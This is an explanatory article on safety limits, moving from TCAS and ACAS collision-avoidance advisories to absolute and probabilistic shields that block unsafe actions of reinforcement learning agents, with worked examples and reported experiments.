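Two years after version 7.1 entered service, EUROCONTROL warned in a bulletin of a new mistake. Some pilots responded to "level off" too strongly, so that a climbing aircraft began to descend or a descending one began to climb, sometimes at a significant rate. This could cause a conflict with another aircraft. The bulletin does not include a frequency to compare with the 23 opposite responses a year under the old advisory.

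Reacting too strongly is probably less dangerous than reacting in the opposite direction, because the pilot at least moves away from the aircraft that triggered the advisory instead of towards it. The danger comes from other aircraft above or below, in the direction the pilot is moving, which the pilot would not have approached by flying level.

The display may again be a factor. For a climbing aircraft, the green band for "level off" runs from zero to a descent of 300 feet per minute, but EUROCONTROL tells pilots to keep as close to zero as possible. Some tolerance is unavoidable because nobody can hold a vertical speed of exactly zero, but the display shows a range of values for a voice command that specifies only one.

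### More calculation and fewer instructions

The newer ACAS X family chooses its advisories differently. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, estimates once a second where each aircraft is likely to be and looks up the possible advisories in a table that its designers computed in advance. Each advisory has a penalty that reflects both the risk of collision and the disruption to the flight, and the system selects the one with the lowest penalty. A European Union regulation (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa.

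The designers reduced the set of speed limits further, although this method could have supported a much finer one. TCAS II version 7.1 still uses limits of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 feet per minute in "Monitor vertical speed", an advisory for pilots who are already within the limit and only need to stay there. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, ACAS Xa uses no limit other than zero. It also replaces the announcement "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" with "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend".

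ACAS Xa reduces disruption mainly by suppressing many advisories where the risk is low. According to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a paper from the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, it produces fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Pilots regain some of the freedom that the graded limits used to give them, without having to interpret anything new.

### When a machine carries out the limit

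An autopilot can easily follow a numerical limit such as 1,000 feet per minute. *Safety and Performance Requirements for new possible altitude capture laws*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, sets out rules for automatically reducing an aircraft's vertical speed as it approaches its selected level, to prevent TCAS II from issuing an advisory. The restriction is graded, much like the old "adjust vertical speed" advisory, but no pilot has to read it. ACAS Xu, the version for remotely piloted aircraft, can also respond to its own advisories automatically.

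Automation removes the misleading green band and the temptation to treat a maximum speed as a target. The aircraft could still move in the wrong direction if an engineer connects something backwards, as happened with the hoists whose supply wires were swapped. But a test before the first flight can find that fault, whereas a pilot may misread a display once after years of reading it correctly.

A machine that holds exactly 1,000 feet per minute still has a thin margin, because it depends on the prediction that this speed is safe, and the other aircraft may do something unexpected. In Chludzinski's simulations, the pilots who obeyed did so as reliably as a machine would. The order to level off helped when the other aircraft ignored its advisory or had no TCAS II, but did not change the number of near-collisions when both complied. The case for giving up a graded limit is therefore strongest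 when a person has to interpret it in a few seconds, and weaker when a machine carries it out and the other party behaves as predicted.

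## A shield for a reinforcement learning agent

Detailed restrictions are practical for software that learns by *reinforcement learning*, because a program can't misread a list of permitted actions the way a pilot can misread a display. A reinforcement learning agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it comes to prefer the actions that bring the most reward.

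The agent has to try actions to discover their effects, and some of them may cause a crash. A penalty for crashing discourages the agent only after it has crashed. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a trained agent that always picks the action it rates best may choose an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore compute the forbidden actions before training and withhold them from the agent during and after training.

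### A water tank as a game

The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, but it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

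The designer writes the rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "in the next step", so G(level < 100) forbids an overflow. The rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. Such rules are *safety* specifications in the technical sense, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety specification, because a late drone may still arrive.

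The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that contains only what matters for the rules. The tank's abstraction covers the water level and the possible flows but leaves out the heater. It must include every event that can happen in the real tank, though it may also include events that never do.

A program then combines the rules and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. In each turn, the environment chooses any development that the abstraction allows, and the agent chooses a valve setting. The agent loses if the play ever breaks a rule. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every case in the model, however unlikely. The game for the water tank has 602 states. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does, and it is the maximal safe set for this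 model. The shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to lie in that region.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 93 to 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in the three seconds after the valve closes. The program derived both limits, which were not in the specification, from the tank's capacity, the flow rates and the three-second rule. Technicians, by contrast, find the right setting for a hoist's limit switch through repeated tests.

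### Deleting the doomed states

A program can solve such a game by starting with all the states that are not failures. It deletes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set, and repeats this until a round deletes nothing.

In a simple example, a cart rolls along a track towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d cells, and its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step, the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, within that range. The cart then moves forward at its new speed and crashes if d is now 0 or less. It cannot reverse, so it can retreat only by slowing down. Each action has exactly one result.

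In the first round, the program deletes the state with speed 2 and distance 1, because even if the cart brakes, it moves one more cell at speed 1 and hits the wall. For the same reason, the program deletes speed 3 at distances 1 and 2. At speed 3 and distance 3, a braking cart does not crash in the next step, so this state stays in the set after the first round. The program deletes it in the second round, because braking leads to speed 2 and distance 1, which is no longer in the set, and keeping the speed leads into the wall. The third round deletes nothing, so the calculation ends.

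A cart that brakes as hard as it can from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 cells, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. A state is safe when d is greater than this distance.

| Speed v | Cells covered while braking | Doomed distances | Round of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 1 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | First |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | First for 1 and 2, second for 3 |

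At speed 2 and distance 4, the cart can brake, which leads to speed 1 and distance 3, or keep its speed, which leads to speed 2 and distance 2. Both states are safe. If it accelerates, it reaches speed 3 at distance 1 and will hit the wall in the next step. The shield therefore blocks only acceleration. A shield that checked only for a crash in the next step would let the cart accelerate.

The stop rule "brake to a halt once the distance is 6 or less" can also protect this cart at every speed. A cart at distance 7 or more will still be at least 4 cells away after one step, which is enough room to stop from speed 3. The controller then needs only one number instead of a set of permitted actions for every state, although the designer still has to know how the cart brakes to find that number. However, a cart that reaches distance 6 at speed 1 stops there permanently, while the shield would let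 it move slowly up to distance 1.

Könighofer and colleagues describe the same calculation in the opposite direction, starting with the unsafe states and adding every state from which the environment can force the agent into one of them. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

### Why no safe intervention can permit more

The finished set contains no failure states, and every state in it has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside. An agent that starts in the set and takes only such actions therefore never reaches a failure. It also never runs out of permitted actions, a property that *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "non-blocking".

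The finished set contains every other safe set, so no safe set can be larger. Each state in a safe set has an action that keeps the agent in that set. The program deletes a state only if it has no action that keeps the agent among the remaining states. While all of a safe set remains, each of its states has such an action, so the program never deletes any of them.

The shield is also maximally permissive. It blocks an action only if the environment could respond by moving the agent to a deleted state. From a state deleted in round n, the environment can force a failure within n steps, so allowing the action would expose the agent to a failure that no later intervention could prevent. Every action the shield permits leaves the agent a way to stay safe for ever.

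The shield is "maximally permissive" relative to its model. With 94 litres in the tank, it blocks the agent from opening the valve even if people are about to take a bath, because the model allows for nobody using any water in the next three seconds.

### Factory supervisors that disable events

The goal of restricting a system as little as possible is older than shields. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied systems that change through separate events. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), gives the example of a machine that is idle, working or down, and changes state when it starts a job, finishes, breaks down or returns from repair.

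A *supervisor* watches events and disables some of them. It can disable only *controllable* events, which *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) lists as a basic requirement. In the original theory, it also cannot force an event to happen, so it is a selective block without a fallback. If the machine must not break down while the repair crew is away, the supervisor has to disable the start of the job, because it cannot disable a breakdown. Similarly, the tank's shield refuses to open the valve because it cannot control how much water flows out afterwards.

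Ramadge and Wonham represent a system's behaviour as the set of event sequences it can produce, some of which the specification marks as legal. A set of sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. They showed that a designer can decide whether a suitable supervisor exists by finding the largest controllable set within the legal one. This largest set exists because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. The same holds in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024), where the supervisor can also force events.

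Könighofer and colleagues place shields within this theory, with the learning agent as the lower-level controller whose actions the shield may disable. Supervisory control usually also requires that the system always be able to complete its task. A safety shield lacks this requirement, so a cart can satisfy its shield by standing still forever.

A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery on the way to its destination, so that it eventually arrives. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the drone delays setting off, the shield has to decide when to force it to move, and the drone might have left by itself a moment later.

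### What the guarantee assumes

The shield's model has to be correct. If the tank's inlet can deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and overflow the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues count any state that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Taken literally, this means the shield permits every action once it observes such a contradiction. A designer could add an alarm or a stop rule, since the contradiction is evidence of a fault, much like a tripped final limit on a hoist. But a stop rule that closed the tank's valve and left it closed would eventually let the tank run dry.

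Könighofer (2026) said in a conference talk that the central assumption of shielding is an accurate model of the world. The model must also include the relevant danger. A shield that can prevent a state labelled "collision" still cannot ensure that a camera system recognises a pedestrian.

The shield must also know the current state. If the cart is moving at speed 2 and its sensor reports distance 4 when the true distance is 3, the shield allows it to keep its speed. The cart then arrives at distance 1, where a crash is unavoidable.

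Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that finding a supervisor is easy when it can observe every event but intractable in general when it cannot. When it cannot observe every event, there may also be no single least restrictive solution. Suppose two valves must never both be open, and the supervisor cannot see whether valve A has opened. It can allow only A to open or only B, but no supervisor can safely allow both, so neither choice is the least restrictive.

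Finally, the number of states must be finite and small enough for a computer to process. According to Ramadge and Wonham, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049 combined states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. Removing details that do not affect safety reduces the number considerably. Continuous positions and speeds must be divided into cells or handled with different mathematics.

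Even a correct model can produce a useless shield. Suppose the cart's brakes might fail in any step. A long enough series of failures would carry any moving cart into the wall, so only a cart at rest is safe. The shield therefore never lets the cart start, and acts as a stop rule instead of a selective block. Designers can avoid this by accepting a small probability of a crash instead of requiring absolute safety.

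### How a shield affects learning

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield that acts before the agent's choice *preemptive* and one that acts afterwards *post-posed*. A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can work with a changing list of actions.

A post-posed shield works even with an agent that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. During training, however, replacing an action makes it unclear which action earned the reward. The designer can penalize the rejected action, which teaches the agent to avoid it, or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second method, the agent may keep proposing the unsafe action indefinitely, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Neither method guarantees that the agent will be safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

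Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions to give it more influence over the replacement. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, or chooses another itself if none on the list is safe. They also show that learning algorithms that converge to an optimal policy without a shield still do so with one, as long as the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for replacing actions stays fixed.

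### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on four kinds of task, including two versions of a robot in a grid.

| Task | Rules the shield enforced | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Only robots without a shield received negative rewards |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only robots without a shield received negative rewards |
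| Car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, while the other still crashed at the end of training |
| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without a diver while there is enough oxygen | Not given | No violations, and the same performance as without a shield |
| Water tank | Keep the level and the valve within their limits | Under 1 second | Both agents found an optimal policy, the shielded one much sooner |

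A shield can work with less information than the agent uses to learn. The car learned from its exact position and heading, but its shield received only the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away.

Shielded agents mostly learned faster, although part of this advantage came from the ranked lists. When a robot listed three unsafe actions, the algorithm could learn from four actions in one step: the three rejected ones and the replacement. In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones found the shortest path. Shielded robots that proposed one action at a time or received penalties learned a worse route.

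Both grid shields used an exact model of the grid, and the submarine's shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's simulator, so the experiments did not test what happens when the model is wrong. They confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, which the proof already implied, and show that the calculation takes seconds for small problems.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar demonstration with two delivery drones. The designers modelled the second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone had no collisions during training and learned its delivery route in a fraction of the time it took without a shield. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but it had to experience collisions during training to learn to avoid them.

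### Tools that build the model automatically

Nearly a decade after the first experiments, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. They attribute this to the lack of software that connects shields to ordinary training programs and to the expertise required to write a formal model.

Their library TempestPy addresses the first problem. For the second, they built MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with hazards such as slippery floors and hostile agents. A user runs one command to generate a formal model from the definition of the grid world and another to calculate the risk of every action in every state, then adds a wrapper around the environment that removes the unsafe actions during training.

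In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught, and −0.01 for each step. The shield was set to allow no risk and was designed for an adversary that could move in the worst possible way, although the actual adversary patrolled a fixed route. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. Without a shield, the agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of catches rose steadily throughout training.

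MiniGridSafe generates the model and the grid world from the same definition, so the two always match. This makes it good for learning the method, but a user with a real robot must still write and check a model. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add that people often find an automatically computed shield hard to interpret. A list of permitted actions for several hundred states may not reduce to a short formula as the cart's shield does.

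TempestPy also has a rule for an agent that is already outside the safe set. If every action exceeds the permitted risk, the shield offers the actions with the lowest probability of failure. This helps when some actions still have a chance of success, but not when failure is certain. At speed 3 and distance 3, the cart will crash whether it brakes or keeps its speed, so the rule ranks the two actions equally, even though braking would reduce the speed of the crash from 3 to 1. To rank braking higher, the shield would need a measure of how bad each failure is.

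### Shields that learn what is safe

Some researchers try to avoid writing the model. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies at the same time, a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. Before each step, the shield estimates how likely a violation is if the agent takes its proposed action and the backup policy controls every later step. If the estimate exceeds a small permitted risk, the backup policy chooses the action instead. They call this "recovery-based" shielding, although the backup normally takes over while the agent is still safe.

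An earlier method, Recovery RL, evaluates an action by what the task policy and the backup policy would do together afterwards, so a reckless task policy can make a harmless action look dangerous. RECREG evaluates an action only by whether the backup policy could keep the agent safe afterwards, much as the fixed-point algorithm keeps a state if any safe action remains. As the backup policy improves, the shield permits more actions.

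If the designer supplies a correct model, RECREG keeps risk within the permitted level from the first step of training. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with ProbShield, which also requires a known model. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with coloured bombs. On one task, it stayed safe in 95.1 per cent of cases, which was below the 96 per cent target but within the margin of error.

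RECREG can also estimate the model from experience, or learn the risks directly without one. The guarantee for an estimated model holds only if the agent has tried every action in every state many times, and halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Some of those trials may be violations that the shield should prevent.

Goodall and Belardinelli also used Seaquest, with a version of RECREG that learned its own model of the game. It earned more reward than the competing methods and had a low rate of violations. The 2017 shield, which had direct access to the simulator, had no violations. The results are not directly comparable because the rules differed, and in one of the new tests the submarine also had to avoid being hit by enemies. The learned shield required much less from its designer but gave a weaker guarantee.

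Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, replace the model with a list of forbidden actions that the user writes. This avoids a long calculation, but the user has to do the planning. For the cart, the list would have to forbid acceleration from speed 2 at any distance up to 6, so the user would have to work out the braking distances by hand. The user can leave the list incomplete and let the agent learn the rest, but the shield cannot block an unsafe action that is missing from the list. Their shield also blocks safe actions that cannot lead to the best result, which speeds up learning but makes the shield less than maximally permissive.

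### Relying on an emergency stop

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) reduces the need for a model by assuming that the agent can always stop safely. Its method, MASE, includes an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere, with human help if necessary.

Under this assumption, there are no doomed states. If every state that has not failed has an action leading back to a safe start, the fixed-point algorithm deletes nothing in its first round. The designer then only needs to check whether the next action is itself harmful, not where it leads several steps later. For the cart, an emergency stop of this kind would be a crane that can lift it off the track at any moment. Ordinary brakes would not qualify, because the cart keeps rolling while it slows down.

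MASE estimates the harm of each action and the largest error expected in that estimate. It permits an action only if the harm would stay within the limit even with that error. If no action passes this test, the agent uses the emergency stop. This combines a selective block with a backup stop rule, as the two limit switches on a hoist do. The agent also receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop, and the penalty is larger when the estimates are more certain. It therefore learns to avoid situations that would require a stop.

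Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two simulated robot tasks in Safety Gym, a standard benchmark suite, using five random seeds for each. MASE kept every episode within the safety limit, while three conventional methods repeatedly exceeded it, even after training. But MASE ended with a lower reward than the other methods, and Wachi and colleagues suspect that its stops were the cause. The error margins were sometimes so wide that the agent stopped when it could safely have continued, and each stop cut short its exploration.

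They consider a guaranteed stop a natural assumption for safety-critical work but acknowledge that human help can be expensive, for instance when the agent is in a hazardous place. In such cases, they suggest that the agent learn to return to the start by itself. The designer would then face the original problem again, because the agent might enter a state it cannot return from.

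## Shields that tolerate a small risk

If a cart's brakes might fail in any step, its shield never lets it move. Many real systems are like this cart. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions a drone that cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft behave very erratically, as well as sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. It is too optimistic to assume that these parts never fail, but if the model lets them fail at any time, the shield blocks all movement, as it does for the cart.

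Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of failure, such as 5 per cent. They replace the game against the environment with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. A limit of zero produces the absolute shield.

The limit usually needs a time span as well. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each step has about a 63 per cent chance of failing within 10,000 steps, and if it runs forever it is certain to fail. Designers therefore often count only the failures within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery.

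### Checking one action at a time

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. An action's risk is the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets how strict the shield is. At 1 it permits only the safest actions, and at 0 it permits everything. At 0.5 it permits any action with at most twice the minimum risk.

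*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that this rule does not limit the total risk. The example could describe a drone flight with three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of a crash or a detour with no risk. The last leg has an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. The limit for the whole flight is 20 per cent.

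With two detours, the drone crashes in 10 per cent of flights. One shortcut raises this to 19 per cent, which is still within the limit, and two raise it to 27.1 per cent. With δ at 0.5, the shield permits the first shortcut because 19 per cent is less than twice the minimum of 10 per cent. If the drone survives, the figures are the same for the second leg, so the shield permits the second shortcut too.

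The standard shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same weakness. It permits an action if the agent can still keep the probability of failure within the limit afterwards. Both shortcuts pass this test because the calculation on each leg ignores the risk already taken. The article acknowledges that a shielded agent can therefore exceed the limit, but accepts this because counting past risk would restrict agents for risks they had already survived.

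That argument is reasonable for a single drone in mid-air, which is no worse off for having taken a shortcut. But an operator who promises a 20 per cent limit is promising it for all the flights that take off. If 1,000 drones take both shortcuts, 100 crash on the first leg, 90 on the second and 81 on the third, which is 71 more than the operator promised. To keep the promise, the shield has to record which route each drone took on the first leg and permit the second shortcut only to drones that took the first detour.

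### One limit and two branches

Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield, even one with memory, can both keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. The absolute shield does both when the limit is zero.

Their proof uses only one random event and two decisions. Suppose a gust carries a drone to the left or the right of a building with equal probability. On each side the drone can choose a safe action or a reckless one, which always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash may not exceed 50 per cent. A drone that is reckless on only one side crashes in half of its flights, which is acceptable, but one that is reckless on both sides always crashes, which exceeds the limit.

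Suppose some shield meets both requirements and the gust has carried the drone to the left, where it proposes the reckless action.

1. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a drone that would have been reckless on the left but safe on the right. That drone was within the limit, so the shield fails the second requirement.
2. If the shield permits the action, it must block the reckless action on the right. Otherwise a drone that is reckless on both sides would always crash. But then it interferes with a drone that would have been safe on the left and reckless on the right, which was also within the limit.

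The shield fails in either case. It observes only the side the gust carried the drone to, but the probability of a crash also depends on what the drone would have done on the other side.

The same argument works for other limits. For a limit of 10 per cent, suppose the drone meets the gust in only one flight in five and is safe in the rest. The overall crash rate then stays within 10 per cent exactly when at most half of the flights that meet the gust end in a crash. For a limit above 50 per cent, the example needs some extra flights that crash whatever the drone does.

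With a hard boundary, a designer can permit every safe action in every state, and the combination is still safe. With a shared risk budget, a shield can permit risky actions on the left branch or on the right branch, but not on both. The set of safe actions is therefore not defined until someone decides how to divide the risk between the branches. The supervisor that could not see valve A had a similar problem, since it could let either valve open but not both.

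A designer can avoid the decision by forbidding the reckless action on both sides, as an absolute shield would. This is simpler to specify but uses none of the risk budget.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose several substitutes for the impossible shield. Two make a fixed assumption about the branches the agent did not enter.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations it did not reach. Its starting budget is the limit minus the minimum risk, which is 10 percentage points for the three-leg flight. Each choice reduces the budget by the extra risk it adds, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The first shortcut uses 9 points. The second also adds 9, but only 90 per cent of the drones get that far, so it would use 8.1. The total would be 17.1, which exceeds the budget, so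 the shield blocks the second shortcut.

With the gust, however, the optimistic shield fails. Being reckless on either side uses the full budget of 50 points, because the drone is on each side in half of the flights. The shield permits both, and a drone that is reckless on both sides always crashes. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that is within the risk limit, but it cannot keep every agent within that limit.

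The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in the other branches. The agent must first lower this worst-case risk by choosing something safer than the worst action. On the three-leg flight, the worst-case risk is 27.1 per cent, so the drone must lower it by 7.1 percentage points to meet the 20 per cent limit. The shield blocks the first shortcut, but the detour lowers the risk by 8.1 points, and the drone may then take the second shortcut. After the gust, the drone has not yet lowered the risk on either side, so the shield blocks the reckless action on both. The shield keeps every agent within the limit but also restricts many that were already safe.

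Both shields take little computation because they need only a running total. A *saturated shield* is harder to build. It keeps every agent within the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. After the gust, one saturated shield permits the reckless action only on the left and another permits it only on the right. Others divide the allowed risk between the two sides, for example by letting the drone be reckless with a probability of up to 30 per cent on the left and 70 per cent on the right. None of these shields permits everything that another does, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof does not provide a general method for computing one.

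### Spending the budget on what the agent does

The *offline* construction approaches a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and a log of choices that the agent made in particular situations. A program goes through the log in order, provisionally permits each choice, and calculates the highest probability of failure that any agent could then reach. If that probability is within the limit, the program keeps the permission.

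If the log begins with a reckless choice on the left, that choice receives the whole budget and the right side gets none. The order of the log therefore matters, because a pointless early risk can use up the budget for a valuable later one.

The *online* construction needs no log. It begins with the same strict shield, records what the agent proposes during an episode, and adds permissions after the episode ends, so it blocks a risky action the first time the agent proposes it, even if the action would have been acceptable.

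Updating in the middle of an episode would remove this delay, but also the guarantee. After the gust, the program would check the reckless action on whichever side the drone was, and the action would fit the budget, so a drone that was reckless everywhere would get permission on either side.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one and one that acted at random. The table shows the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 20 per cent. Its local shield compares actions by the difference in their risk, not the ratio.

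| Task | Failures without a shield | Actions permitted by the absolute shield | Local shield: failures / actions permitted | Offline shield: failures / actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Small drone delivery | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Large drone delivery | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

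An absolute rule can be needlessly restrictive. In the corridor, the absolute shield allowed only one action in fifty, although the agent was already within the limit.

The local shield had no effect in two of the tasks and left the agent over the limit. The original version, which uses ratios, would not have helped, because the safest policy in all four tasks carries no risk. Any multiple of zero is zero, so that version blocks every risky action, just as the absolute shield does. On the large drone delivery task, however, the local shield stayed within the limit and permitted more than the offline one. A designer can find out whether the local shield will stay within the limit only by testing it with a particular agent, and a different agent might exceed the limit.

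The two simple substitutes did poorly. With the optimistic shield, the greedy agent failed in 58.6 per cent of large drone deliveries, nearly three times the limit. The pessimistic shield permitted almost exactly the same actions as the absolute shield. The online shield stayed within the limit. It permitted 73.3 per cent of actions on the large delivery, close to the offline figure, but only 53.8 per cent on the small one.

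The constructed shields depend on the agent repeating itself. For the random agent on the small delivery, the offline shield permitted 72.2 per cent of actions, no more than the absolute shield, even though its log contained a million steps. Presumably a random agent seldom reaches the same situation by the same route twice. A version that ignores the route and considers only the current state permitted 81.2 per cent. With the greedy agent, that version permitted only 23.9 per cent, far less than the offline shield.

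The shields ran fast enough to be practical. The slowest combination checked about 700 actions per second, compared with 2,700 for the absolute shield on the same task, and no shield added more than 500 megabytes of memory. However, all of them require the correct probabilities.

### An agent that divides the risk in advance

The impossibility proof assumes that the agent gives the shield only its proposed action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) attaches a remaining risk budget to each state and requires the agent to declare, with every action, a budget for each state that might follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget. Each budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state.

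Before the gust, a drone with a risk budget of 50 per cent can assign 100 per cent to either side and nothing to the other, or 50 per cent to each. The shield then enforces the split the drone declared. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent under this shield stays within the limit, and that the best safe policy remains available, apart from a small loss if the minimum risks are only approximate.

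This does not contradict Heck and colleagues, because the agent commits before anyone knows which branch will occur. The agent, rather than the shield, must now decide how to divide the risk. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore has to learn how to budget the risk as well as how to act.

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield instead divides the overall risk limit among the steps, so that the risks permitted at each step add up to no more than the limit. A limit of 10 per cent could become 5 per cent for the first step, 2.5 per cent for the second, and so on. If the backup policy can meet the overall limit from the start, the shielded agent meets it too. *ProSh* (2025) also attaches a budget to each state, but this budget limits average future harm, and the method does not need a known model.

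### When nobody knows the probabilities

Designers often have to estimate the probabilities from data. If a drone drifted sideways in 2 of 20 trials, the best single estimate is 10 per cent, but the true figure could easily be twice as high. If designers treat the estimate as exact, the shield may permit too much risk.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a range for each probability and assumes the worst values within it. With enough data, the ranges shrink and the shield permits more actions. But data alone cannot show that an event is impossible, because a rare event may not have happened yet, so the designer must either know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur.

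In simulations that included a version of Pacman, shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety with small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields met it but earned less reward until they had many samples, and on one task the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the experiment could not detect a small excess of failures and is weaker evidence than the proof.

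The robust method collects its data before it builds the shield, so it doesn't address how to collect that data safely. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent trains and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. If an action's estimated risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield assumes 30 per cent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10 per cent and permits it, which lets the agent learn more.

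In one task, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may lead to an unsafe state. Without a shield, the trained agent took the higher-reward road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. When the shield covered only the next 75 steps instead of 100, the unsafe share returned to 40.1 per cent. The designer therefore has to choose the time span as carefully as the risk limit.

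Caution about unknown probabilities did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft-avoidance task, about 8 per cent of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe with the default robust shield, compared with 7.3 per cent without a shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers data on it. The shield then keeps the agent there, because less familiar routes have wider ranges of possible probabilities and look more dangerous even when they are safer. To counter this, the agent bypasses the shield in 5 per cent of its steps by default and picks a random action from the full set. The shield also does not account for past risk, so it gives no overall guarantee.

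*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids modelling the environment. The agent chooses among *options*, which are sequences of actions such as driving to the next junction. A neural network learns to estimate the probability that an option will stay safe until it ends. It learns from a simpler check that covers only the next step, and the experiments assumed that this check had correct rules and perfect sensors.

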